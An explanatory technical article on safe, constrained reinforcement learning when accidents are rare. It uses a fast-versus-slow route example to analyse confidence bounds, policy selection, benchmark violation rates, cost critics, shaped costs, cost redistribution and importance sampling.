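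A uniform prior treats an accident in every second episode as just as plausible as one in every million, which few engineers believe about a car. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including background knowledge in the prior, and warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later. For instance, if a company treats an upper bound of 30 as the cost of the fast route, it will prefer any alternative with a known cost of 20, even when everything it knows about roads and cars suggests that the fast route costs far less. An informative prior can shorten the test considerably, but the certificate's reliability then depends on how accurate the prior is.

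Engineers can't simply count training episodes toward the 300,000, because the policy changes after every batch. If 300 batches of 1,000 episodes pass without a violation, the rule bounds the average violation probability of the 300 policies that produced them. The last policy may be the worst of these, since each batch without a violation moves the policy toward the fast route. To certify the last policy, engineers have to freeze it and run it again.

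### Constraining an upper confidence bound

To account for uncertainty in the estimate $\hat J_C$, engineers compute an upper confidence bound $U$, which exceeds the true expected cost with probability at least $1-\delta$. They then accept a policy only if $U \le d$, rather than requiring only that $\hat J_C \le d$.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the primary work, states the rule for returns, with a lower bound in place of the upper one. The user picks a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes as a training set to find one candidate policy, then tests that candidate on the rest. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance meets the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

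The method therefore keeps the current policy until it has enough data. Thomas and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 50 episodes, no new policy passed their strictest bound in any of 100 trials. New policies did pass with 900 episodes, or with 400 when they used cross-validation to limit overfitting in the search. Looser bounds needed less data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) ran the method for comparison at a confidence of 0.1 or even 0, which leaves little or no guarantee.

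The choice of bound matters even more when violations are rare. The looser bounds of Thomas and colleagues rest on Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, or on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They call algorithms that use these bounds "semi-safe", because the assumptions are reasonable but false. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same scheme to language models, with a learned model that scores how harmful each response is. Their main test uses

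$$U = \bar C + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of $m$ sampled costs and $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. If every sampled cost is zero, then $\bar C$, $\hat\sigma$ and therefore $U$ are all zero, and the policy passes. A route policy that always takes the fast route would pass a 1,000-episode test 90% of the time, although the nominal error rate is 5%. The bootstrap has the same defect, since resampling zeros yields only zeros. Graded scores for every response are unlikely to be all zero, so the defect matters less in the setting Chittepu and colleagues study. It would matter a great deal if someone carried the test over to rare accidents.

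Chittepu and colleagues also mention a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that costs have a known maximum. The bound is valid for rare accidents but extremely conservative, as the route example shows.

| Bound, at 95% confidence | Quiet episodes needed to certify a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 2, and the result means nothing |
| Rule of three | about 300,000 |
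| Strict bound of Thomas and colleagues, with cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | about 860,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | about 15 billion |

An upper bound on cost can be used to reject a policy, but it doesn't indicate how to improve it. Suppose CPO used the rule-of-three bound in place of the measured cost. After a batch in which no episode had a cost, its condition would be $29.9 + 0 \cdot \Delta \le 0$, which no step satisfies. Even a policy that never takes the fast route would fail this condition, and the recovery step would have no gradient to follow. In the Lagrangian method, λ would rise by $29.9\eta$ after every such batch, but the cost gradient it multiplies would still be zero. Belzner and Wirsing shift weight from reward to cost when confidence in safety is low, which helps only if some episodes have a cost.

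In practice, the bound therefore serves as a check at the end of training, and the rule needs a safe fallback until a policy passes. The route company can use the slow route, but a company with a new kind of machine may have no baseline whose safety anyone has established. If the test takes place on real roads, a policy exactly on budget would also cause three accidents, on average, during the test.

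### Choosing among policies with clean records

Engineers usually train several policies with different settings and random seeds, save many versions along the way, and keep the one with the best reward among those that appear safe. When violations are rare, this procedure favours dangerous policies.

Suppose 100 versions of the route policy each run for 10,000 test episodes. Half are safe, taking the fast route 10% of the time and meeting the budget, and half are unsafe, always taking the fast route. About 45 of the safe policies and 18 of the unsafe ones finish without an accident. The unsafe policies earn a reward of 1 and the safe ones 0.1, so choosing the highest-reward policy among those without an accident selects an unsafe one.

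With a longer test of 30,000 episodes, each unsafe policy has only a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 50 shows none is still 92%.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) uses a selection rule of this form. It searches for an additional cost function that helps existing methods eliminate violations, training policies with 50 candidate functions at a time. It keeps the 10% of candidates with the fewest violations, but once more than 10% have none, it keeps those with the highest reward. This is reasonable on the paper's benchmark, where an unsafe policy usually commits a violation within a few episodes. If accidents were as rare as in the route example, the same rule would favor cost functions whose policies had avoided accidents by luck.

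Thomas and colleagues designed their held-out test to prevent this. If two policies each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does can reach 10%, so they allow only one candidate per test and use data that played no part in choosing it. In the example, the selected policy would have to survive 300,000 fresh episodes, and a policy that always takes the fast route would almost never do so.

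Repeating the whole procedure after a failure brings the problem back. The original paper put the chance of ever accepting an unsafe policy over $k$ rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$, which reaches 1 after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. Engineers can instead correct for the number of candidates in advance. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) divides δ among its $L$ candidates. For 50 route policies, this would raise the requirement for each policy from 300,000 episodes without a violation to about 690,000. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass. This is a weaker guarantee, and hard to accept if one unsafe policy can cause a catastrophe.

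### How often violations occur in the benchmarks

Most evidence that constrained training works comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2019, and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. The usual limit in Safety Gymnasium is an average cost of 25 per episode. In the navigation tasks, a robot typically incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a hazard, so it can touch hazards about 25 times per episode on average and still satisfy the constraint.

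Some researchers set the cost limit to zero, but violations continue. In experiments by He and colleagues, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used version of the Lagrangian method, still incurred costs after training had converged. CPO reached zero cost only when the limit was −1, which is impossible to meet, and it then earned much less reward. Negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

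Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give the most detailed recent figures in *SB-TRPO*. Their method computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. They compared it with ten existing methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks at the highest difficulty level, with a cost limit of zero. They trained each method for 20 million time steps from each of five random starts and averaged the metrics over the last 50 episodes. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO.

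| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes with a violation | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: episodes with a violation | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 32% | 2.4 | 14% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 34% | 2.1 | 18% | −0.89 |
| Point Push | 21% | 0.43 | 23% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 29% | 0.53 | 7% | −1.4 |
| Car Circle | 1% | 7.5 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0% | 860 | 0% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2% | 49 | 1% | −3.8 |

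SB-TRPO arguably offers the best compromise between safety and reward, but its policies still violate the constraint in 21–34% of episodes on the four Goal and Push tasks. CPO is safer on three of these tasks, largely because it makes almost no progress on them. In videos of Car Goal, its robot stays away from the area where the task takes place.

Wagner et al. attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost, so most updates carry little information about near misses. They infer this explanation from the fact that every method falls short, and did not run an experiment that varies sparsity alone. He et al. came closer to such a test by assigning a cost to every step toward a hazard. CPO then quickly reached zero violations but lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero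 with good reward.

"Sparse" describes a much higher violation rate here than in the route example. Each update uses a batch of 20,000 time steps, or 20 episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. With violations in 21% of episodes, fewer than one batch in 100 would contain none. An accident that occurs in one episode in 10,000 is more than 2,000 times rarer.

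Wagner and colleagues observed something closer to the failure at issue on Car Circle, where the robot earns reward for circling close to a boundary. Policies that had reached nearly zero cost sometimes became unsafe again for a while, because the update doesn't measure how close a safe policy is to the unsafe region. When the estimated cost gradient is zero, the required cost reduction is also zero, and SB-TRPO takes a step based only on reward, as CPO does. The robot soon crosses the boundary again, and training corrects it. With the route policy, that correction could come only after many thousands of episodes.

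Success on these benchmarks shows that a method can trade reward against cost when it has plenty of violations to learn from. A method that fails at this is unlikely to handle rarer violations. Success may also carry over when rare and common violations have the same cause. For example, a robot that learns to keep its distance from hazards will avoid rare severe collisions as well as frequent light ones. But success is weak evidence about accidents that depend on conditions training almost never produces, such as a patch of ice on the fast route. The evaluations also cover too few episodes to detect such accidents, since by the rule of three a perfect record over 50 episodes is compatible with a violation probability of about 6% per episode. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards that operate during deployment.

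## Cost critics trained on few violations

In principle, a cost critic solves the problem of batches without accidents, because a critic fitted to earlier batches still predicts a cost for the fast route. If its predictions are exact, every trip at $q = 0.5$ contributes 0.25 to the gradient estimate. This is the true gradient, so even a batch of one episode gives the right answer. At λ = 1, the cost gradient then cancels the reward gradient in every batch.

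The update to the multiplier λ can also use the critic's predicted cost instead of the measured cost. The predicted cost averages about 0.5 over the batch, so λ rises by about $0.4\eta$ in each batch. With the measured cost, λ would fall by $0.1\eta$ in every batch without a violation.

### When the critic's predictions can replace accidents

The critic has to learn its prediction for the fast route from recorded accidents. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 accidents, which requires about a million fast trips. At $q = 0.5$ that is two million episodes, as many as one accurate gradient estimate needs without a critic. But with a critic, these episodes can be collected over many updates while the policy changes, and then used at every later update.

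This works only if old accidents remain informative. They do in the route example, because the danger of the fast route does not depend on $q$. In a longer task, the cost that follows an action also depends on what the policy does next. An accident that an early policy caused after entering a bend is therefore weak evidence about the danger of entering the same bend under a later policy that has learned to brake.

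The critic also has to retain what it learned from the accident. Suppose each update moves its prediction for the fast route 10% of the way towards the average cost of the fast trips in the latest batch. One accident among 500 fast trips makes that average 20, so the prediction rises by about 2. After 22 batches without an accident, only a tenth of that increase is left. The prediction is correct on average, but its typical error is about 100%. Moving only 1% of the way each time cuts the error to about 32%, but the critic then needs hundreds of batches to learn.

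An error of that size is tolerable if it affects all actions alike. With a prediction of 0.5 instead of 1, the policy update is proportional to $1 - 0.5\lambda$, so the measured cost raises λ to 2 and the policy still ends up near its budget. Shmueli and Shperberg likewise note that rescaling all of their learned model's predicted costs by one positive factor does no lasting harm when real episodes set the multiplier. But raising the multiplier cannot compensate for a prediction of exactly zero.

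### Actions with no recorded violation

The chance that $n$ fast trips include no accident is about $e^{-n/10{,}000}$. Twenty batches at $q = 0.5$ contain 10,000 fast trips, so the chance that none has an accident is 37%. A critic fitted to accident-free trips predicts zero cost for the fast route and fits the data perfectly.

This error occurs in Shmueli and Shperberg's two-action example, where λ grows without limit but the policy stays unsafe. The policy picks the action with the highest value of $r - \lambda \hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost. With $\hat c = 0$ for both actions, the safe one scores 0 and the unsafe one scores 1 for any λ.

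If the critic predicts 0.01 for the unsafe action, a hundredth of the true cost, the action's score becomes $1 - 0.01\lambda$, which turns negative once λ passes 100. If λ grows by 0.1 per update, the policy switches to the safe action after 1,000 updates, so the underestimate only delays the constraint. If the critic predicted zero, the score would stay at 1 however large λ grew, and the policy would never switch.

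Standardising the cost advantages, as Shmueli and Shperberg do in their algorithm, removes most of this delay because it scales up even small differences between the critic's predictions. But if the only differences in a batch are the critic's errors, it scales up those too.

Because a single multiplier cannot correct errors that differ between actions, a critic with data on only some dangers can steer the policy toward the others. Suppose the route example has a second fast route with the same reward and accident rate, but no accident has occurred on it yet. The critic predicts a cost of 1 for the old fast route and 0 for the new one. As λ rises past 1, the policy switches from the old route to the new one, and its expected cost does not change.

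Shmueli and Shperberg also measured the error in their model's predictions. They prove that the gap between real and imagined cost equals the error in the current step's cost plus the error in the predicted next state, weighted by its effect on the remaining cost, with both averaged over the states that the real system visits. The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. The shortfall was 33% in a simulated battle with eight units a side and 35% on a simulated two-legged robot. In the battle, errors in the current step's cost accounted for very little of the shortfall. A critic trained on imagined episodes can therefore be badly wrong even if it recognises every violation it is shown, because the model fails to predict that the team will reach states where violations occur.

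With a budget of zero casualties in that battle, a learner that ignored cost lost 5.28 units on average. Setting λ from imagined cost reduced the average to 2.49, and using measured cost reduced it to 2.05. The difference between the last two is about as large as the spread between runs, so it only weakly supports using measured cost. The large drop from 5.28 is stronger evidence that a moderately biased critic is useful. However, nearly every early episode in these battles contained casualties to learn from.

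### Too few accidents to fit

A handful of accidents is better than none, but the critic's training objective may barely register them. At $q = 0.5$, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is right 99.995% of the time. Accuracy is plainly the wrong measure here, and most critics minimise squared error instead. If the critic predicts zero for every trip, its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{20{,}000} \times 10{,}000^2 = 5{,}000.$$

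A perfect critic, which predicts 1 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, has an error of 4,999.5, only 0.01% lower than that of a useless critic. In an unweighted average over millions of episodes, that difference is still enough to identify the right answer. But when a large network trains on a few thousand episodes at a time, random variation between batches can easily obscure it.

Some common loss functions remove the difference almost completely. The cost predictors of Shmueli and Shperberg use a smooth absolute loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that outliers do not dominate training. For the fast route, with the usual switch at an error of 1, the best constant prediction $x$ minimises

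$$0.0001\,\big(10{,}000 - x - \tfrac12\big) + 0.9999 \cdot \tfrac{x^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $x \approx 0.0001$, but the true expected cost is 1. Because the loss is linear for large errors, an accident of cost 10,000 affects the prediction no more than one of cost 2, so the prediction reflects the accident's probability but not its severity. This does little harm in the battles, where losing a unit costs 1. With costs as rare and severe as those in this example, the critic would underestimate the expected cost by a factor of 10,000, and more data would not correct the error.

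Engineers can make the accidents count for more by showing them to the critic repeatedly, or by giving them a higher weight. They then have to correct the predictions for the altered proportions. Neither step adds information about what the accidents have in common. If the data contain three accidents and all three happened in the rain, the critic may learn that rain is dangerous and that the fast route in sunshine is not. (Some methods instead train a failure predictor on weaker agents, which fail more often.)

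### Underestimation from minimising over noise

Even a critic whose errors average out to zero produces estimates that are too low once an algorithm starts choosing actions by them. Let $Q(a)$ be the true expected cost of action $a$ in some state and $Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$ the critic's estimate, where the noise $\varepsilon(a)$ has mean zero. Let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest true cost. The minimum over all actions cannot exceed the value at $a^*$:

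$$\min_a \big(Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)\big) \le Q(a^*) + \varepsilon(a^*).$$

Taking the expectation of both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q(a) + \varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] \le Q(a^*) = \min_a Q(a).$$

If two actions both cost 1, and each estimate is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the lower estimate is 0 three times out of four and averages 0.5. Q-learning-style algorithms use this minimum as the training target for the preceding state, so the error spreads backwards from state to state.

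Rare accidents make the bias much larger because the noise is so skewed. With 1,000 recorded trips on each of the two equally dangerous fast routes from the earlier example, each estimate is zero with probability 90.5%, and a single accident raises it to 10. The lower estimate is above zero only if both routes have had an accident, which has a probability of about 0.9%. Its expected value is therefore 0.09, about one-eleventh of the true cost of 1. With five such routes, the expected value of the lowest estimate is practically zero.

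Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that this bias causes many of the violations seen during constrained training. When the policy is over budget, CPO and the Lagrangian method update it to lower the predicted cost, which moves it towards actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, even though neither method takes an explicit minimum. The proof of this step uses a condition from earlier work on reward critics, which requires the estimates to be no higher than the truth, on average, for the policy that the true costs would have produced. Because this condition assumes part of the conclusion, the measurements are more important evidence than the proof.

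Gao and colleagues trained policies with CPO and with the PID Lagrangian method, then compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 fresh episodes. The predictions were consistently and clearly too low in every environment they show. Training two critics separately and using the larger prediction, the reverse of a standard remedy for overestimated reward, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

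Their own remedy, MICE, adds an artificial cost near states where violations have occurred. A memory stores the unsafe states that the previous iteration's policy visited, each compressed to a shorter vector. For a new state, MICE finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. A stored state at distance zero adds 1 to the sum, one at distance 0.1 adds about 0.09, and one at distance 1 adds 0.001, so the extra cost is confined to close surroundings. MICE then adds $\beta c^I$ to the recorded cost when it trains the critic. The weight β rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high.

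Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six random starts for each method. MICE exceeded the limit much less than the other methods during training and earned similar or better reward. In four tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout. Replacing the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and using 5 led to more violations than using 3. The benefit therefore depends on where MICE adds cost, and adding the same amount everywhere does not reproduce it.

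It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to rare accidents. With a budget of 25, every batch refills the memory. In the route example, the memory would hold an accident for one iteration and then be empty for about twenty on average. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing datasets where unsafe states are difficult to sample, as in driving, which would solve the problem of the empty memory. The adjustment of β is harder to fix. Because the true expected cost is unknown, MICE estimates it from the costs of sampled episodes. In a batch without accidents that estimate is 0, so a critic that correctly predicts 1 for the fast route appears to overestimate, and β falls. The reference value used in the measurements has the same weakness, since even for a policy that always takes the fast route, 1,000 fresh episodes contain no accident 90.5% of the time.

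### Learning a rare probability from ordinary steps

So far the critic has learned from the total costs of whole episodes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses smaller pieces. It relies on the fact that the chance of an accident from one state is the average of the chances from the states that can follow it:

$$u(i) = \sum_j P(i,j)\,u(j),$$

with $u = 1$ at an accident and $u = 0$ at a safe arrival, and $P(i,j)$ the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. A batch version, least-squares TD, estimates each $P(i,j)$ by counting observed moves and then solves all the equations at once. It can assign a sensible probability to an accident without ever having observed a complete path to one.

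Suppose an accident on the fast route takes four stages: the car skids, leaves its lane, misses the chance to recover and hits the barrier. Each stage follows the one before with probability 1/10, so the probability of an accident is 1 in 10,000. Estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes a million trips if engineers count accidents. If they can start the simulator at any stage, they can estimate the four probabilities separately and multiply them. With $n$ starts at each stage, each estimate has a relative variance of $9/n$, and their product has about $36/n$. A 10% error then requires $n = 3{,}600$, or 14,400 simulated steps in total.

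Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove that such savings are general. When a system has $n$ states and the rare event becomes exponentially rarer as $n$ grows, the data needed to average whole episodes can also grow exponentially. They show that the relative variance of least-squares TD grows no faster than $n^3$. They confirm this on a row of 20, 40 or 80 states, where the process moves one step at a time and tends to get stuck in certain regions for exponentially long periods. Least-squares TD accurately estimated both the average time until escape and the exponentially small probability of leaving at the far end.

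The theorem requires that each state has a starting probability of at least a fixed fraction of $1/n$, that every state can be reached from every other through steps that are not themselves rare, and that long jumps are very unlikely. The second condition effectively fails in the original route example, where the accident is a single event with probability 1 in 10,000. There are no intermediate stages to learn from, so TD can only count accidents. A tyre that bursts without warning is an accident of this kind, whereas a skid that builds up over several seconds does have intermediate stages.

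Ordinary training breaks the condition on starting states. In their main experiments, Cheng and Weare drew the starting states uniformly, so the process began in dangerous regions as often as anywhere else. They then repeated the experiments with starting states drawn from the process's long-run distribution, where the transitional states are very rare. This time the error grew exponentially with $n$. With 80 states, the equations usually had no unique solution, because some states were missing from the data.

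The four-stage accident shows why. Suppose $N$ ordinary trips begin at the start of the fast route, $N_1$ of them reach the first stage, $N_2$ the second, $N_3$ the third and $N_4$ end in an accident. The TD estimate multiplies the observed proportions:

$$\frac{N_1}{N} \cdot \frac{N_2}{N_1} \cdot \frac{N_3}{N_2} \cdot \frac{N_4}{N_3} = \frac{N_4}{N}.$$

This is exactly the share of trips that ended in an accident. The gain has vanished completely, and a million trips are necessary again.

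Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps part of its advantage over whole-episode averages if trips reach the same dangerous state in different ways. Cars may skid on the slow route as well as the fast one, or may have skidded under earlier policies, and what happens after a skid may not depend on how it began. TD can pool all of those records, which whole-episode averages keep separate, provided the state description includes everything relevant, such as speed and road surface. Without such varied records, someone has to start episodes in dangerous states deliberately, which is feasible in a simulator but seldom acceptable on a road.

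Cheng and Weare's theorem also doesn't cover the critics used in deep reinforcement learning. They analyse a table with one entry per state and solve the equations exactly, whereas deep reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network a little at a time. They note that step-by-step TD converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Their result shows that a small dataset can contain the information, but not that a standard cost critic will extract it.

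### Near misses and hand-made costs

If the data contain too few accidents, engineers can attach a cost to a more frequent event, most naturally a near miss. Suppose one fast trip in 100 involves a skid and one skid in 100 ends in an accident. Engineers could then assign a cost of 100 to every skid and no extra cost to the accident. The expected cost is $q \times 0.01 \times 100 = q$, the same as before. At $q = 0.5$, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains five skids on average, and only 0.7% of batches contain none. The relative error of the cost estimate falls from 447% to 45%, which would otherwise take 100 times as many episodes.

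The figure of 100 depends on what fraction of skids end in accidents. Estimating that fraction to within 10% takes about 100 accidents, although these can come from historical records instead of training. The fraction may also change as the policy learns. Suppose training eliminates three quarters of the skids, all of them harmless and at low speed, so that one in 25 of the remaining skids ends in an accident. The measured cost falls by 75%, but the accident rate on the fast route is still 1 in 10,000. Some accidents also have no near misses, so the substitute cost doesn't include them.

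The experiments by He and colleagues show how sensitive training is to the exact form of such a cost. Their main hand-made version charges a robot for every step towards the nearest hazard:

$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to that hazard. This is the cost with which CPO reached zero violations but lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian kept its reward and came close to zero. In an appendix they removed the floor at zero, so that moving away from a hazard earned a credit. Neither method then got rid of violations. As long as the nearest hazard stays the same, these costs add up to the difference between the first distance and the last, so a robot that drives straight through a hazard and out again pays nothing.

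Another version assigned a cost of 1 to every step that did not increase the distance, so even a robot that stood still incurred a cost at each step. Violations fell to zero or nearly zero, but the reward of both methods collapsed.

Such costs reduce reward because they penalize approaching a hazard even when the approach is safe. A robot whose goal lies just behind a hazard has to approach it. In the route example, suppose engineers assign a cost of 100 to a skid and keep the cost of an accident at 10,000. The expected cost doubles to $2q$. The budget of 0.1, which was meant to limit only accidents, now also covers skids, so it allows only $q = 0.05$ and the best permitted reward is cut in half.

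AutoCost, the search procedure of He and colleagues, finds a better compromise. The cost function it selected is a small neural network with 41 parameters that takes only the robot's hazard sensor readings as input and adds a band of extra cost around each hazard. Added to the ordinary cost, it brought both methods to zero violations on four combinations of task and obstacle, three of which were not used in the search. A hand-tuned safety margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but with much less reward. The searched cost still lowered reward compared with training on the ordinary cost alone. The combined cost also stayed above its limit of zero even after real violations had stopped, so researchers had to count real violations to establish that the result was safe, which is easy on this benchmark and hard when accidents are rare.

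### Redistributing the cost of an accident

Cost redistribution aims for a dense signal that leaves the problem unchanged. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, start from recorded episodes with a single label each: 1 if a monitor stopped the episode because of a violation, and 0 otherwise. They train a sequence model $\hat C$ to predict this label from the part of the episode seen so far. The new cost of a step is the change in the prediction,

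$$\tilde c_t = \hat C(\tau_{0:t}) - \hat C(\tau_{0:t-1}),$$

and the last step receives an additional correction, $C(\tau) - \hat C(\tau)$. When these costs are added up, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the total is exactly $C(\tau)$.

The equivalence theorem holds because leaving every episode's total cost unchanged also leaves every policy's expected cost unchanged. The same policies therefore meet the budget, the same policy is optimal, and the Lagrangian is identical for every λ.

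With a perfect model in the route example, choosing the fast route would immediately incur a cost of 1. A safe arrival would then add a cost of −1, and an accident would add 9,999. A critic could learn the danger of the fast route from the immediate cost, which appears in every fast trip.

The theorem guarantees less than this, however. It holds for any sequence model, because the final correction absorbs the model's errors. It holds even for a model that predicts zero everywhere, which leaves the costs unchanged. Redistribution also does not change the total cost of an episode without violations, which is still zero, so a multiplier that follows the measured cost falls just as before. A critic that learns the first action's cost by adding up the costs of the whole episode gets the same targets of 0 or 10,000 as without redistribution. Only a critic that learns from one step at a time, as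 in TD learning, can benefit.

Two of the theorem's conditions differ from Gelo and colleagues' definition of the constrained problem. First, the theorem uses undiscounted totals, while the definition uses a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a cost of 10,000 at step 100 counts as about 3,660, but moving it to the first step makes it count in full. A policy that met its budget before redistribution may then exceed it. Second, the new costs depend on everything that has happened in the episode, while the definition treats them as a function of the current state and action. If the critic receives only the current state, it averages over the histories in the dataset, and a new policy may produce different histories.

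Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical region, and report that violations fell roughly fivefold. The critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost until a car was about to commit a violation, whereas the critic trained on redistributed costs predicted rising cost as the car approached traffic. Reward did not fall significantly ($p = 0.35$), though with five training runs the test could have missed a considerable drop. The method also tolerated stop labels that were up to 15 steps early or late.

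The sequence model had plenty of violations to learn from, because the 5,000 recorded episodes for each task came from policies that ignored safety, and the highway task counted even coming too close to another car as a violation. In the route example at $q = 0.5$, 5,000 episodes have a 78% chance of containing no accident, which would leave the model no cost to redistribute. Gelo and colleagues also caution that their model learns statistical associations, so it may assign cost to circumstances that accompany violations without causing them.

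### Learned fear and deliberate pessimism

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) extended an accident's influence to nearby states. It addressed agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget it once it disappears from their recent data, and then repeat it. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last few states before it, within a "fear radius", into a store of dangerous states. It puts other states into a store of safe ones. It trains a fear model to distinguish the two and, when training the agent, subtracts the model's output, multiplied by a fear factor, from the value of a state.

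One accident with a fear radius of 20 yields 21 examples of danger, all from the same accident. These are enough to steer the policy away from the fast route, but the strength of the signal depends little on expected cost. Suppose the fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, and half of the safe ones come from the fast route. It gives the fast route a danger of about two thirds and the slow route zero, whether accidents happen once in 100 trips or once in a million. How strongly the policy avoids the fast route depends on the fear factor, which the designer chooses. This can be sensible for catastrophes that nobody would accept, however rare, but it does not enforce a limit on expected cost.

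*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) kept an explicit limit on the probability of failure and applied it to a deliberately high estimate. It adapted conservative Q-learning, a technique for learning from fixed datasets, to train a critic that overestimates the chance of failure. In five simulated robot domains, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches to safe exploration. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared such a critic with the known answer in a simple control problem and found that it erred on the side of caution.

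This kind of pessimism corrects for the mismatch between the actions in the data and those the current policy would take, so it should help most with actions that are rare in the data. It should help less with the fast route, which the data cover well. At $q = 0.5$, half of all trips take this route, and nearly all of them are uneventful. A critic could still add a margin to every estimate, but a margin that is the same for all actions cancels out of the cost advantages and doesn't change the direction in which the policy moves.

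Later work developed both ideas. MICE cites intrinsic fear as a forerunner and replaces the fear model with distances to stored states, and *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continued the work on fear signals. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the critic predicts the whole distribution of future costs, and the multiplier responds to the worst part of that distribution instead of the average. This can correct a critic that underestimates severe outcomes already in its data. If the data contains no accidents, however, even the worst cost the critic can learn to predict for the fast route is zero.

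## Sampling violations more often and correcting with importance weights

In a simulator, engineers can make rare accidents happen more often. For example, they might put ice on the road a thousand times as often as in reality, then count each resulting accident at a thousandth of its cost. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### Why the average stays the same

Let $\tilde p(\tau)$ be the probability of episode τ under the proposal distribution, the altered distribution from which the simulator draws episodes. The importance weight of an episode is its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal:

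$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\tilde p(\tau)}.$$

Multiplying each cost by its weight cancels the alteration:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau \tilde p(\tau)\,\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\tilde p(\tau)}\,C(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau) = J_C.$$

The gradient works the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \nabla J_C.$$

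Any probability that the simulator leaves unchanged cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight. If only the weather differs, the weight is the true probability of the weather divided by its altered probability, and computing it doesn't require a formula for how the car moves.

The cancellation requires only the support condition, which is that $\tilde p(\tau)$ must be positive for every episode that has a cost and can really happen. If the proposal never produces some kind of accident, the sum omits the cost of that accident, no matter how much data is collected.

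A cost estimate can leave out episodes without cost, but the same batch is often used to estimate the reward gradient. Suppose every fast trip in the simulator ends in an accident, so each has a weight of 0.0001. The cost estimate is correct, but the weighted reward of the fast route is near zero because the batch contains none of the safe trips that earn almost all of that reward. Estimating the reward from a separate batch, in which accidents occur at their normal rate, avoids the problem.

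### The route example with more accidents

At $q = 0.5$, let the simulator raise the accident probability on the fast route from 1 in 10,000 to 0.1.

| Episode | True probability | Probability in the simulator | Weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route, accident | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Fast route, no accident | 0.49995 | 0.45 | 1.111 | 0 |
| Slow route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

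A batch of 1,000 episodes now contains about 50 accidents. Each adds 10 to the total, so the average is 0.5, the true expected cost. The relative error is $\sqrt{0.95/50}$, or about 14%, down from about 450%. Ordinary sampling needs roughly a million episodes for that accuracy. The estimate of the cost gradient, whose true value is 0.25, has the same relative error.

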